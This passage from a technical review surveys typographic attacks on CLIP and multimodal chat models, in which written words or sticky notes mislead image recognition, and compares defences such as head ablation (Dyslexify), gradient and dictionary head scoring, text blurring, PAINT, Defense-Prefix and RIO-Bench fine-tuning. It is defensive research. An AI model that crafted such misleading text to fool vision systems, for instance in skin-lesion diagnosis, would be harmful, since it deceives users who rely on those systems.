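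| Sparse CLIP feature | Shared for dogs and cats | Each feature is part of the embedding itself |

The last two rows may differ because the methods have different training objectives. An autoencoder only has to rebuild CLIP's vectors, and the ones in these studies learned from ImageNet, where a dog seldom appears with the word "dog", so separate features for the animal and the word are more efficient. Sparse CLIP learned from web pictures and their captions. A caption about a dog can go with a photograph of one or with a logo that spells the word, so a single feature can represent both. Neither result shows which units the ordinary model actually uses, because the same vector can often be written as a sum in more than one way.

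If the features are separate, the effects of the word and the object combine only in the label's score, as in the two-dimensional example of the apple and the iPod, and a typographic attack can work without a unit that responds to both. The results of switching features off support this account for part of the error, but the way Joseph and colleagues chose those features also favours it. They looked for features that are more active on average when a picture has a word on it. A feature that responds to both tigers and the word "tiger" would be active on only a few of the attacked pictures, and on some of the clean ones as well, so they would probably have missed it. Some of the remaining errors may well depend on such features.

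To test whether CLIP uses the same features for a written word and the object it names, one could switch off the features most active for a single written word, then check whether the word still misleads CLIP and whether CLIP can still recognise the object. Only the word's effect should change if the features are separate, while object recognition should change too if they are shared.

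## Switching off text-reading heads

Information about a written word can reach the class token only through attention heads. If a few heads carry most of it, switching them off should make the model label the object correctly again without retraining. Hufe and colleagues tested this with Dyslexify, a method for finding such heads and switching them off, which they presented at ICLR in 2026.

### How Dyslexify chooses heads

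Dyslexify first ranks the heads by how much they attend to writing. Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with very little writing in them and printed text at the bottom, in the two lowest rows of patches. For each head, they measured how the class token spreads its attention over the patches. If Aₜ is the weight on patch *t*, the head's score for one picture is

T = (sum of Aₜ over the patches with text) / (sum of Aₜ over all patches),

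and its total score adds up the scores for all the pictures. The weight that the class token puts on itself doesn't count. A head that puts 0.5 on the class token, 0.4 on the text and 0.1 on the rest of the picture therefore scores 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 14 rows of patches would score about 0.14, because the text takes up two of the rows.

Most heads in ViT-B had no clear preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and all of these were in the second half of the network. The accuracy of the team's word probes started to climb steeply only after the layers containing these heads.

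A head can attend to writing without copying anything useful from it, so Dyslexify also tests what happens without each head. It works down the ranking, using ImageNet-100 training pictures with and without a wrong name printed on them:

1. Switch off the next head, along with the heads already chosen.
2. If accuracy on the pictures with printed names doesn't rise, turn the head back on and try the next one.
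3. If it does rise, but accuracy on ordinary pictures is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, stop without adding this head.
4. Otherwise, leave the head off and continue.

The search also ends after ten unhelpful heads in a row.

Switching off a head here means setting what it writes into the class token to zero. The head still writes into the patch tokens. Because this is done while the model is running, the result includes indirect effects and any compensation by later layers, unlike the mean-ablation of direct effects.

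### Results with printed words and sticky notes

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after switching off the chosen heads in five OpenCLIP models.

| Model | Heads off | Pictures with printed wrong names | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
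| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

The gains on attacked pictures range from 16.7 to 22.1 points. In each model, switching off these heads closed 60% to 75% of the gap between attacked and ordinary pictures.

Hufe and colleagues select 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG. Their totals for the four larger models look too low because they are based on 12 heads per layer. ViT-L/14 has 16, and Liu and colleagues also report 16 for the larger models, which would give ViT-bigG 768 heads. If Hufe and colleagues only miscounted the total, the selected heads make up 3.4% of ViT-bigG's heads instead of 4.5%. If they searched only 12 heads per layer, they missed a quarter of the candidates in the larger models.

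The search keeps only heads whose removal helps on the training pictures, so some improvement there is certain. Photographs of real notes are a better test because the search did not use them. Object accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100 and by 15 to 22 points on PAINT. On the Disentangling photographs, the gains ranged from 9 points for ViT-g to 31 for ViT-B. The chosen heads therefore carry information from handwritten words as well as from words in the three printed fonts that the team used.

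On more specialised pictures, the gains varied widely. When wrong names were printed on the photographs, accuracy rose by 20 to 29 points for food but by as little as 3.5 points for aircraft. Aircraft also had the largest loss on unaltered pictures, where ViT-L's accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The one-point limit applies only to ImageNet-100, so losses elsewhere can exceed it.

### A test on skin lesions

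Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to classify photographs of skin lesions. A misleading word on a photograph can make the model label a malignant lesion as benign. The researchers used one collection, ISIC2019, to choose a new set of heads to switch off, then tested the altered model on that collection and three others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

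| Collection | Ordinary pictures | Pictures with misleading words | Same pictures, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

Switching off the heads undid nearly all of the damage on the melanoma pictures, but less than a third of it on HAM10k. When the pictures had no misleading words, switching off the heads lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on ISIC2019 and raised it on the other three, by as much as 4.5 points on HAM10k. Reading text presumably does little to help that model, since the diagnosis doesn't depend on text in the picture.

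The results show that specialised training on medical images doesn't remove the error. They are weaker evidence about the risk in a clinic, because the team added the words digitally and the model was already wrong about most BCN20k and HAM10k pictures.

Hufe and colleagues found that probes recovered added words more accurately from a related X-ray model than from the lesion model. They suggest that the X-ray model learned to detect writing from markers on X-rays, such as the "R" for the patient's right side.

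### Changing the heads by degrees

Setting a head to zero is an all-or-nothing change. To see whether the error follows the amount of information the heads take from the picture, Hufe and colleagues left the chosen heads on and changed their attention. They set the class token's weight on itself to a number α and rescaled the weights on the patches to share the rest:

new weights = [α, (1 − α) · A / ‖A‖].

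Here A is the list of weights on the patches, and ‖A‖ is their sum. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on the patches with a note and 0.2 on the other patches. Setting α = 0.6 raises the class token's weight to 0.6. The patches share the remaining 0.4 in the same proportions as before, so those with the note get 0.3 and the others get 0.1. With α = 1, the head copies nothing from the patches.

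The team raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the attacks became less effective as α rose. Their figure caption states the opposite, but according to both the formula and the main text, a larger α suppresses the written word. Liu and colleagues later tried five values of α on heads they had chosen differently, and also found that object accuracy under attack rises with α.

A gradual response is stronger evidence than a single on/off comparison because it is harder to explain as a side effect of damaging the model. However, α scales everything the head copies from the patches, including anything it copies from the object. The test therefore shows that the error depends on what these heads copy from the image, but not that they copy only words.

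### A head that reacts to watermarks

In ViT-B, the head with the highest attention score is head 5 in layer 6, counting from zero. Hufe and colleagues measured the share of its attention that goes to the image patches rather than the class token. This share was consistently higher for pictures with printed words than for ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures.

The ordinary pictures fell into two groups, one with low attention to the patches and one with high attention. The team found watermarks, copyright tags and other incidental writing in the high-attention group. The head therefore responds to writing that nobody added for the experiment.

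One possible explanation is that the class token serves as an attention sink, a token that a head attends to when it has nothing to copy. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it always has to attend to something. By attending to the class token, this head would take little information from a picture without writing, which would help explain why switching the head off reduces performance so little on ordinary pictures.

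The head's total attention to the patches is also a fairly good detector of added words. When a picture with an added word is compared with one without, the total is higher for the picture with the word 88.7% of the time. Even a perfect detector of writing would score below 100%, because some of the "clean" pictures already contain writing.

### Random directions and a gradient score

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures. With all of ImageNet-100's training pictures, its search took about an hour for ViT-B and nearly seven hours for ViT-H on one graphics processor. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published a faster method that scores heads without labels for what the pictures show. It needs 1,280 pictures with words added along one edge, as well as the positions of those words. Scoring took between 8 and 46 seconds, depending on the model.

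Attention alone doesn't show what a head copies, so their score also uses the value vectors. For a direction u in the space of a head's output, let Vⱼ be the dot product of u with the value vector of token *j*. The head's output along u is then

F = Σⱼ Aⱼ Vⱼ.

Liu and colleagues asked how F would change if the head attended slightly more to token *j*. They took the derivative with respect to sⱼ, the token's attention score before the conversion to weights:

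∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F).

Attending more to one token means attending less to the others, so F rises only if the token has more of u than the current weighted average.

Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on a patch with a word, 0.4 on a patch with the object and 0.2 on a background patch. The values of V for these patches are 2, 1.5 and 0. Then F = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the derivatives are 0.24, 0.04 and −0.28. The method sets negative values to zero, then averages the text patches and the other patches separately. This gives 0.24 for the text and (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02 for the rest, so the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.02) ≈ 0.92. The head attends equally to the word and the object, but its output along u depends much more on the word.

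The directions are random, 16 for each dimension of the head. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that if one random direction in 100 lined up well enough with a text concept, 459 draws would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. However, a head's score is the average over all the random directions, not the best single score, so the argument doesn't really explain why the method works.

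A simpler explanation follows from the formula. Averaged over random directions, the positive part of the derivative for patch *j* is proportional to Aⱼ‖vⱼ − o‖, where vⱼ is the patch's value vector and o is the head's whole output. Apart from the final ratio, the method therefore measures how strongly the head attends to the text patches and how much their value vectors differ from the head's output, so it may not need concepts at all.

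The method searches only the last fifth of the layers and, by default, selects the heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. It sets α to 1 in these heads. On RTA-100, object accuracy rose from 50–61% to 69–76%, depending on the model, and text confusion fell from 31–46% to 13–23%.

Very few heads can make a large difference. In ViT-H/14, Liu and colleagues varied the threshold:

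| Heads changed | Object accuracy on RTA-100 | Text confusion | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Four heads account for more than half of the improvement from 15, while another nine add nothing to object accuracy.

With the text-reading heads switched off, the model stops choosing the written word for some pictures but still labels them wrongly. In ViT-B/16, text confusion on RTA-100 fell by 18 percentage points but object accuracy rose by only 12, and the share of pictures given another wrong label grew from 13% to 19%. Either the objects in those pictures were hard to recognise, or the heads had also carried information that helped to recognise them.

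### A dictionary for each head

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with features from their sparse dictionaries for single heads. A shared decoder adds up the features from all the heads in a layer to predict what the attention step writes into the residual stream. An ordinary dictionary for the whole layer can mix several heads in one feature, making it hard to tell which head the feature belongs to.

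They used these features for two scores. One is the gradient score from July, with the features as directions. The other, the clarity score, needs neither added words nor labels. It takes the pictures that activate a feature most and averages the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of every pair:

clarity = average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of pictures.

A feature for Siamese cats has a high clarity score because its pictures look alike. The pictures for a text feature have little in common except the writing, so its score is low. Among the published examples from ViT-B/16, two text features score 0.23 and 0.27, and two object features score 0.70 and 0.72. A head's score is the average of its features' scores, and the method picks heads that score more than one standard deviation below their layer's average.

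The clarity score can be misleading because it relies on CLIP to measure which pictures are alike. CLIP gives pictures with the same written word similar embeddings, so a text feature can look like an object feature if the same words recur. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding words to the pictures they used for scoring. They also switched off each late head individually and measured how much object accuracy recovered under attack. In ViT-B/16, the clarity ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with these effects without added words, but only 0.17 when every picture carried one of the same five words. In ViT-H/14, the correlation fell from 0.28 to zero. Comparing the same pictures with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, gave correlations of 0.59 and 0.28 for the two models, respectively, even with the five words.

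On a larger set of ordinary pictures, the clarity score reached correlations of 0.71 and 0.40 in the two models. A gradient score that uses no dictionary reached 0.65 and 0.40. The dictionary therefore adds little for someone who only wants to rank heads and can add words to pictures. It matters more for the clarity score, whose correlations fell to 0.49 and 0.12 with a dictionary that mixes heads.

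The November paper also introduces gating, which leaves the chosen heads alone unless they are unusually active. For each head, Liu and colleagues measured the length φ of the vector it writes into the class token, and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ over ordinary pictures. The model then suppresses the head for a new picture only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ.

They chose θ separately for each model and each way of selecting heads, to maximize accuracy on half of an attacked image set. In four of the ten cases, the best value was 0.25. If φ followed a normal distribution, a head would exceed that threshold on about 40% of ordinary pictures, so the gate would often act when nothing unusual is happening. At 1.5, the best value in two other cases, the share would be about 7%.

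### How the methods compare

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. All columns except the first show object accuracy under attack. The writing in IN-100-Text comes from an image-editing model. Defense-Prefix, the learned vector in the labels, is included for comparison.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text |
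|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, figures from Hufe and colleagues | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Random directions (July) | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Dictionary, clarity score (November) | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
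| Dictionary, gradient score (November) | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score with gating | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Gradient score with gating | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The July row comes from the earlier paper, and Liu and colleagues left that method out of their November comparison. The July method needs no training, yet it does better than both ungated dictionary methods in three of the four attacked columns. Dyslexify does somewhat worse in most columns, but the difference depends on whose figures one uses. Hufe and colleagues searched with far more labelled pictures than Liu and colleagues used for the rerun, and their PAINT result is slightly better than that of either November method.

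Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by at most one point on average. The one larger loss was in ViT-bigG/14, where choosing heads by clarity lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, from 85.4% to 82.1%. Gating reduced this loss to 0.4 points, but it also weakened the protection, lowering object accuracy by 4 points on RTA-100 and 9 on Disentangling.

The Disentangling column needs care because Liu and colleagues reported an undefended average of 51.3% in July and 45.6% in November, for the same five models and what should be the same 180 photographs. They seem to have scored fewer photographs in November, since the July percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 180 and the November ones to whole numbers out of 160. Materzyńska and colleagues used 20 objects and 8 attack words, which makes 160 combinations. The other 20 photographs probably show each object without a misleading word.

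The numbers of correct answers fit this explanation well. Each model got 19 or 20 more pictures right in July than in November, as we would expect if 20 easy pictures had dropped out.

The November comparison seems to mix the two versions of the picture set. The scores for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are consistent with 180 pictures and those for the new methods with 160, so the older methods' scores include about 20 extra, easy pictures. If the older methods got all 20 right, their averages on the other 160 would be about 64% for Defense-Prefix and 59% for the rerun of Dyslexify, with 76% for the July method. The clarity score's lead on this set is therefore larger than the table suggests, and the two gradient scores are about equal.

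### Where the heads are

These methods search different parts of the network, so the heads they find can't be the same in every model.

| Method | Layers it examines | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | The last four | A letters head in layer 22 of ViT-L/14 |
| Dyslexify | All | High attention scores only in the second half, with the highest in ViT-B in layer 6 of 12 |
| Random directions and dictionaries | The last fifth | Several text-reading heads in every model |

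In ViT-L/14, the last fifth of the layers is roughly the last four, which Gandelsman and colleagues examined. In ViT-B/16, it is only layers 10 and 11. Neither search could have found ViT-B's head 5 in layer 6, because both covered only later layers.

Yet the July method and Dyslexify protect ViT-B about equally well. Object accuracy on RTA-100 was 68.7% with heads from the last two layers switched off and 68.3% with Dyslexify's heads switched off. The heads may work in sequence, with the head in layer 6 making heads in layers 10 and 11 attend more to the writing, so switching off either stage would weaken the same signal. Alternatively, Dyslexify's eight heads may include some of the same late ones. Switching off the middle and late heads separately and then together would help distinguish these explanations, but neither team reports such a test.

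Text-reading heads also aren't spread evenly across layers. Liu and colleagues found them in most layers in the second half of ViT-B/16, but found hardly any in layers 22 to 26 of ViT-H/14. It's also unclear whether different methods identify the same heads. The letters head found with TextSpan in ViT-L/14 is L22.H8, while the text features that Liu and colleagues show for that model belong to L23.H13. They may have switched off both heads, but their paper doesn't list the heads they switched off.

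In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the whole route of the attack instead of only its last stage. They treated OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 as a network of connections between attention steps and MLPs. They gave the model a picture with an added word, then replaced the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from the same picture without the word. If the score for the written word hardly changed, they discarded the connection. The remaining connections formed the route.

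They found such routes for 13 words that worked well as attacks. To block them, they worked out how each component's output typically changes when the word is present, and subtracted that change. With large printed words, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet pictures with those words rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.2 points, or by about 7 points when the method was used to block words around the edge of the picture.

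Blocking only the connections into early layers made the attacks less successful, while blocking random connections did not. This is consistent with the late heads passing on something that earlier layers produced. Żukowska and colleagues worked from 13 known words, so it is less clear how well their method would stop an attack that uses a new word.

Żukowska and colleagues also found that repeated searches give different results. When they looked for the connections that recognise an ordinary ImageNet category, using different pictures of it each time, two searches shared 60% to 80% of all the connections that either found. They conclude that the model has several overlapping ways to do the same job. If this is also true of reading, a list of text-reading heads is one of several that would work.

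### What switching off heads shows about the cause

All of these experiments change the model and observe a different label, so unlike probes and recordings, they are causal tests. But the chosen heads may not be special, since damaging any late heads might weaken the written word's effect. Hufe and colleagues report no test with random heads. Liu and colleagues ran one in November, drawing 20 random sets of heads from the late layers of each model, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity. The table gives the change in object accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

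| Model | Heads chosen by clarity | Average random set | Best of 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The chosen heads beat every random set, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. Random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points on average, so the choice of heads matters. Still, some random sets did well, which suggests that many late heads carry some information about the written word, so a random draw sometimes includes enough of them.

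Individual heads also seem to respond to different words. Liu and colleagues describe a picture of a boar with "cauliflower" in neon letters and a picture of a melon with "pot" written on a note. In ViT-B/16, head 7 in layer 10 responded to the writing in the boar picture but not in the melon picture, and head 11 in layer 11 responded fully only to the writing in the melon picture. So switching off one head may stop some attacks and leave others unaffected.

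Switching off all the heads that the July method chose still left text confusion on the Disentangling photographs at 31% for ViT-L/14 and 27% for ViT-bigG/14. Some information about the word must therefore reach the class token through other heads.

A head that encodes the written word may encode other things too. Bu and Gandelsman point out that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. They were writing about the pooling heads of the ResNets, but the small losses on aircraft and the growing share of third labels suggest that the same is true of the heads switched off here.

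It is also doubtful that the scores distinguish heads that read words from heads that respond to anything that looks like writing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the gradient score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, even a blank or solid border gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects about as well as real words did, so some of that model's "text-reading" heads may simply attend to borders, where the method puts its words. Borders without writing gave a much worse ranking in ViT-H/14, so the larger model's heads are more specific to text.

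The model most likely works out a word's meaning in earlier layers, where MLPs and other heads process the patch tokens. The evidence above doesn't show that the text-reading heads do this themselves. Like TextSpan's letters head, they can only copy what earlier layers have put into the tokens. Only one MLP follows the last attention step, and its direct effect on the embedding is probably small, so what a last-layer head copies from the patches must already be close to the meaning.

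Dyslexify barely affects that processing, because it changes only what the chosen heads write into the class token. The patch tokens can still encode the word after the model's prediction has changed back to the object.

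## Limits of the repair: lost reading ability, simpler alternatives and chat models

Switching off text-reading heads helps CLIP name the object in a picture but makes it worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss on IIIT5K, the set of pictures of single words. CLIP had to choose the right word for each picture from a list of 50 or 1,000 words. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after Dyslexify.

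| Model | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5 → 25.0 | 29.2 → 11.4 |
| ViT-L | 65.8 → 35.5 | 35.8 → 15.3 |
| ViT-H | 63.5 → 51.3 | 35.0 → 26.4 |
| ViT-g | 65.1 → 51.4 | 37.3 → 27.3 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8 → 54.5 | 45.1 → 29.4 |

The losses range from 8.6 to 30.5 points, but all five models still read far better than chance, which is 2% on the short list. The scores before the repair are surprisingly low, since OpenAI's small ViT-B/32 scored 69.4% with 1,000 words in tests by Materzyńska and colleagues. The two teams probably worded the labels differently, so the drops are more informative than the scores.

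The loss of reading ability is also evidence that Dyslexify found the right heads. Switching off heads might raise object accuracy under attack through general damage that happens to affect printed words most, but such damage should also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. On the three ordinary collections that Hufe and colleagues tested, no model lost more than 1.7 points, while reading fell by 12 to 31 points on the short list. The search for heads didn't include a word-recognition test, so it didn't guarantee that reading would fall. The evidence would be stronger if Hufe and colleagues had also reported how much reading a model loses when the same number of random heads is switched off.

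ViT-H and ViT-g lost the least reading ability on both lists, yet their object accuracy on pictures with printed wrong names rose the most. This can happen because a picture of a single word contains no object to compete with the word. Suppose a note adds 0.10 to the written word's score, and the object adds 0.06 to the score of its own name. If switching off heads cuts the note's contribution to 0.04, the label changes from the written word to the object. In a picture that shows only the word, 0.04 may still be enough to put the right word first.

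Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. None of the head-removal studies tested attackers who adapt to the defence. Hufe and colleagues consider such adaptive attacks infeasible because attackers can't optimise written words with gradients. However, attackers could still try many words and keep those that work.

### Blurring the text

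A much simpler repair is to remove the writing before the picture reaches CLIP. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran a text-detection program on each picture and heavily blurred every area of text it found. The table gives object accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet-100 pictures with wrong names printed on them.

| Defence | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
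| None | 46.9 | 51.9 | 54.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Dyslexify | 66.8 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Blurring | 68.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Both | 67.9 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 80.5 |

Blurring did better than Dyslexify at every size, by 2 to 11 points. It closed 79% to 90% of the accuracy gap between attacked and ordinary pictures, compared with 60% to 73% for Dyslexify. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points.

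Hufe and colleagues accept that blurring is a strong defence, but reply that it adds a step for every picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no work afterwards. That difference matters to someone who sorts millions of pictures. The team also argues that blurring reveals nothing about how the model makes the error, while Dyslexify shows that knowledge of a model's parts can lead to a working repair. This is a good reason to study the heads, but not a reason to choose Dyslexify for protection.

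A better argument for Dyslexify would be that blurring only works if the program finds the text. The comparison used words in three ordinary digital fonts, which are probably easy to detect. Hufe and colleagues don't report the same test on photographs of handwritten notes, where Dyslexify is known to help.

When Dyslexify switches off 29 heads in ViT-g, the model is still 11 points less accurate than when the words are blurred, so at least about that much of the remaining error must come from writing that still affects the embedding. Adding Dyslexify to blurring brought no real gain in any model, which is expected if the chosen heads affect the error only by carrying information about the text.

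### Retraining the image encoder

Ilharco and colleagues proposed a repair called PAINT (Patching with Interpolation) in 2022. It has two steps:

1. Train the image encoder further on pictures with wrong names printed on them, with the real object or scene as the correct label.
2. Mix the old and new weights: θ = (1 − α)·θ_old + α·θ_new.

If a weight was 0.40 before the extra training and 0.60 after it, α = 0.35 gives 0.47. Ilharco and colleagues mixed the old and new weights because further training on one task tends to reduce a model's accuracy on others. They chose the α that gave the best average accuracy on the new task and ImageNet. A network with averaged weights often works when both sets of weights share a starting point, though this isn't guaranteed.

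They trained on pictures of scenes with computer-printed labels and tested on their 110 photographs of objects with real notes. The accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose by 41 points on the photographs and fell by less than one point on ImageNet. The objects in the photographs weren't among the training categories, so the model's learned ability to disregard text extended beyond those categories. The larger models were easier to repair, even though they were more vulnerable to begin with.

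When Azuma and Matsui applied PAINT to OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy on the same photographs rose from 50.0% to 58.2%, a much smaller gain. They used a smaller model and different training pictures, and either could explain the difference.

### Changing only the labels

Azuma and Matsui's own repair, Defense-Prefix, changes neither encoder. With its learned vector, "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training adjusts the vector to lower

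L = −log p(correct label) + 3·KL(p_old ‖ p_new).

The first term uses a picture with a wrong name printed on it, and is low when CLIP identifies the real object using the prefixed labels. The second term uses the clean version of the picture and measures how much the prefix changes CLIP's label probabilities. Without the second term, average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

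Average accuracy on photographs with notes was 64.5% with the learned vector just before the class name, but 55.7% with it at the end of the label. Using three vectors instead of one lowered accuracy to 48.1%, little better than no defence.

The table gives Azuma and Matsui's average accuracies for ViT-B/32 in per cent.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Printed wrong names | Photographs with notes |
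|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

PAINT did better on printed words, which resemble the ones in its training pictures, while Defense-Prefix did better on real notes. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their method, Defense-Prefix, depends less on what the text looks like.

Defense-Prefix also works with other models that use CLIP's text encoder. The makers of RegionCLIP, the object detector, trained its image encoder further, so a repair to CLIP's image encoder wouldn't transfer to it. With printed words in every region, adding the prefix to the labels raised RegionCLIP's score on COCO from 25.0 to 41.0, without lowering its score on clean pictures. The gain was much smaller, from 11.0 to 14.4, when the detector also had to find the objects itself.

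Hufe and colleagues compared Defense-Prefix with Dyslexify on OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | ImageNet-100, ordinary | Aircraft, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 79.8 | 36.4 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 81.7 | 32.9 |
| Dyslexify | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 34.6 |

Defense-Prefix leads by 22 points on the Disentangling photographs, but Dyslexify leads by 9 points on RTA-100, which deserves more weight because it is much larger and more varied. Defense-Prefix's gain on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures probably comes from training the prefix on that collection, since its accuracy on aircraft fell.

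Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in July 2026 and found the same order for ViT-L, with smaller gaps. Defense-Prefix raised accuracy on the Disentangling photographs by 32 points in ViT-B/16 but by less than 2 in the two largest models. On the PAINT photographs, however, the largest model gained the most, so the prefix isn't always less useful in larger models.

### Why new labels can help

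A repair that changes only the text side of CLIP can work because the error depends on both of the embeddings being compared. The image embedding contains information about the written word, and the label's embedding determines how much that information affects the similarity score.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first number stands for the object and the second for the writing. The label "apple" is (1, 1), "iPod" is (−1, −1), and an apple with an "iPod" note is (1, −1.5), so "iPod" wins by 0.5 to −0.5. Suppose a prefix changes the labels to (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3). The scores become

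apple: 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, iPod: −1 + 0.45 = −0.55.

The label is "apple" again, although the picture's embedding hasn't changed. Someone who wants to know what is written on the note can compare the same embedding with ordinary labels. Defense-Prefix therefore preserves the model's ability to read, which Dyslexify partly removes. It also works with embeddings that a user has already stored.

The head-removal experiments show that the error depends on what certain heads add to the embedding, but not that those heads are faulty. The same heads cause no error on many of the pictures when the labels give less weight to written text. A successful repair shows one place where a change can prevent the error, but there may be others.

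### Chat models read the patch tokens

Many chat models that accept pictures contain an image encoder like CLIP's. They typically pass the encoder's patch tokens through a small network to a language model, rather than comparing one image embedding with a list of labels. Dyslexify leaves the patch tokens almost unchanged, so the language model can still find the written word in them. Hufe and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

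A chat model also can't simply ignore text, because people ask it to read signs, menus and documents. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, made a test called RIO-Bench that covers both abilities. It uses photographs for which other researchers had already collected questions about the text and labels for the objects. Each photograph appears in four conditions:

| | Original picture | Picture with a misleading word |
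|---|---|---|
| Question about an object | Recognise the object | Ignore the added word |
| Question about text | Read the text | Read the right text and ignore the added word |

For the object questions, the model usually chooses from four options, and the added word names one of the wrong ones. At the hardest level, that option is closely related to the right answer. For the text questions, a language model supplies the added word, which is a plausible wrong answer such as "Go" where a sign reads "Stop". The added word never covers text already in the image.

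Qwen3-VL-8B, a chat model from Alibaba, answered 96.1% of the object questions correctly on the original pictures and 72.4% on pictures with misleading words. Accuracy was lower when the words were closer in meaning to the right answer, falling to 66.2% at the hardest level.

Liu and colleagues switched off text-reading heads in the image encoders of seven chat models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Many of these encoders have no class token, so the team scored each head by what it writes into the first patch token, in the top left corner. They assumed this token collects information about the whole picture. They then set the chosen heads' output to zero in every token.

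Average gains on the attacked object questions ranged from 0.01 to 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 70.1% to 71.7%. If the team used all 3,166 test pictures at each of the three levels, the smallest gain is one more correct answer out of about 9,500. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. The gains on attacked pictures are much smaller than in CLIP, where the same approach raised object accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points, though Liu and colleagues call them substantial.

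The most likely reason for the difference is that a chat model can read the word without these heads. The patch tokens that cover the writing already contain information about it, and the language model can attend to them directly. The top-left token may also be a poor substitute for the class token, in which case the method would have chosen the wrong heads. Testing heads chosen by a different rule would help distinguish these explanations.

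### Training a chat model to read or ignore

Waseda and colleagues got far larger gains by training each model on 16,000 examples from RIO-Bench. The examples were either all object questions with misleading words or an equal mixture of object and text questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training | Objects, original | Objects, attacked | Text, original | Text, attacked |
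|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, object questions only | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixture | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
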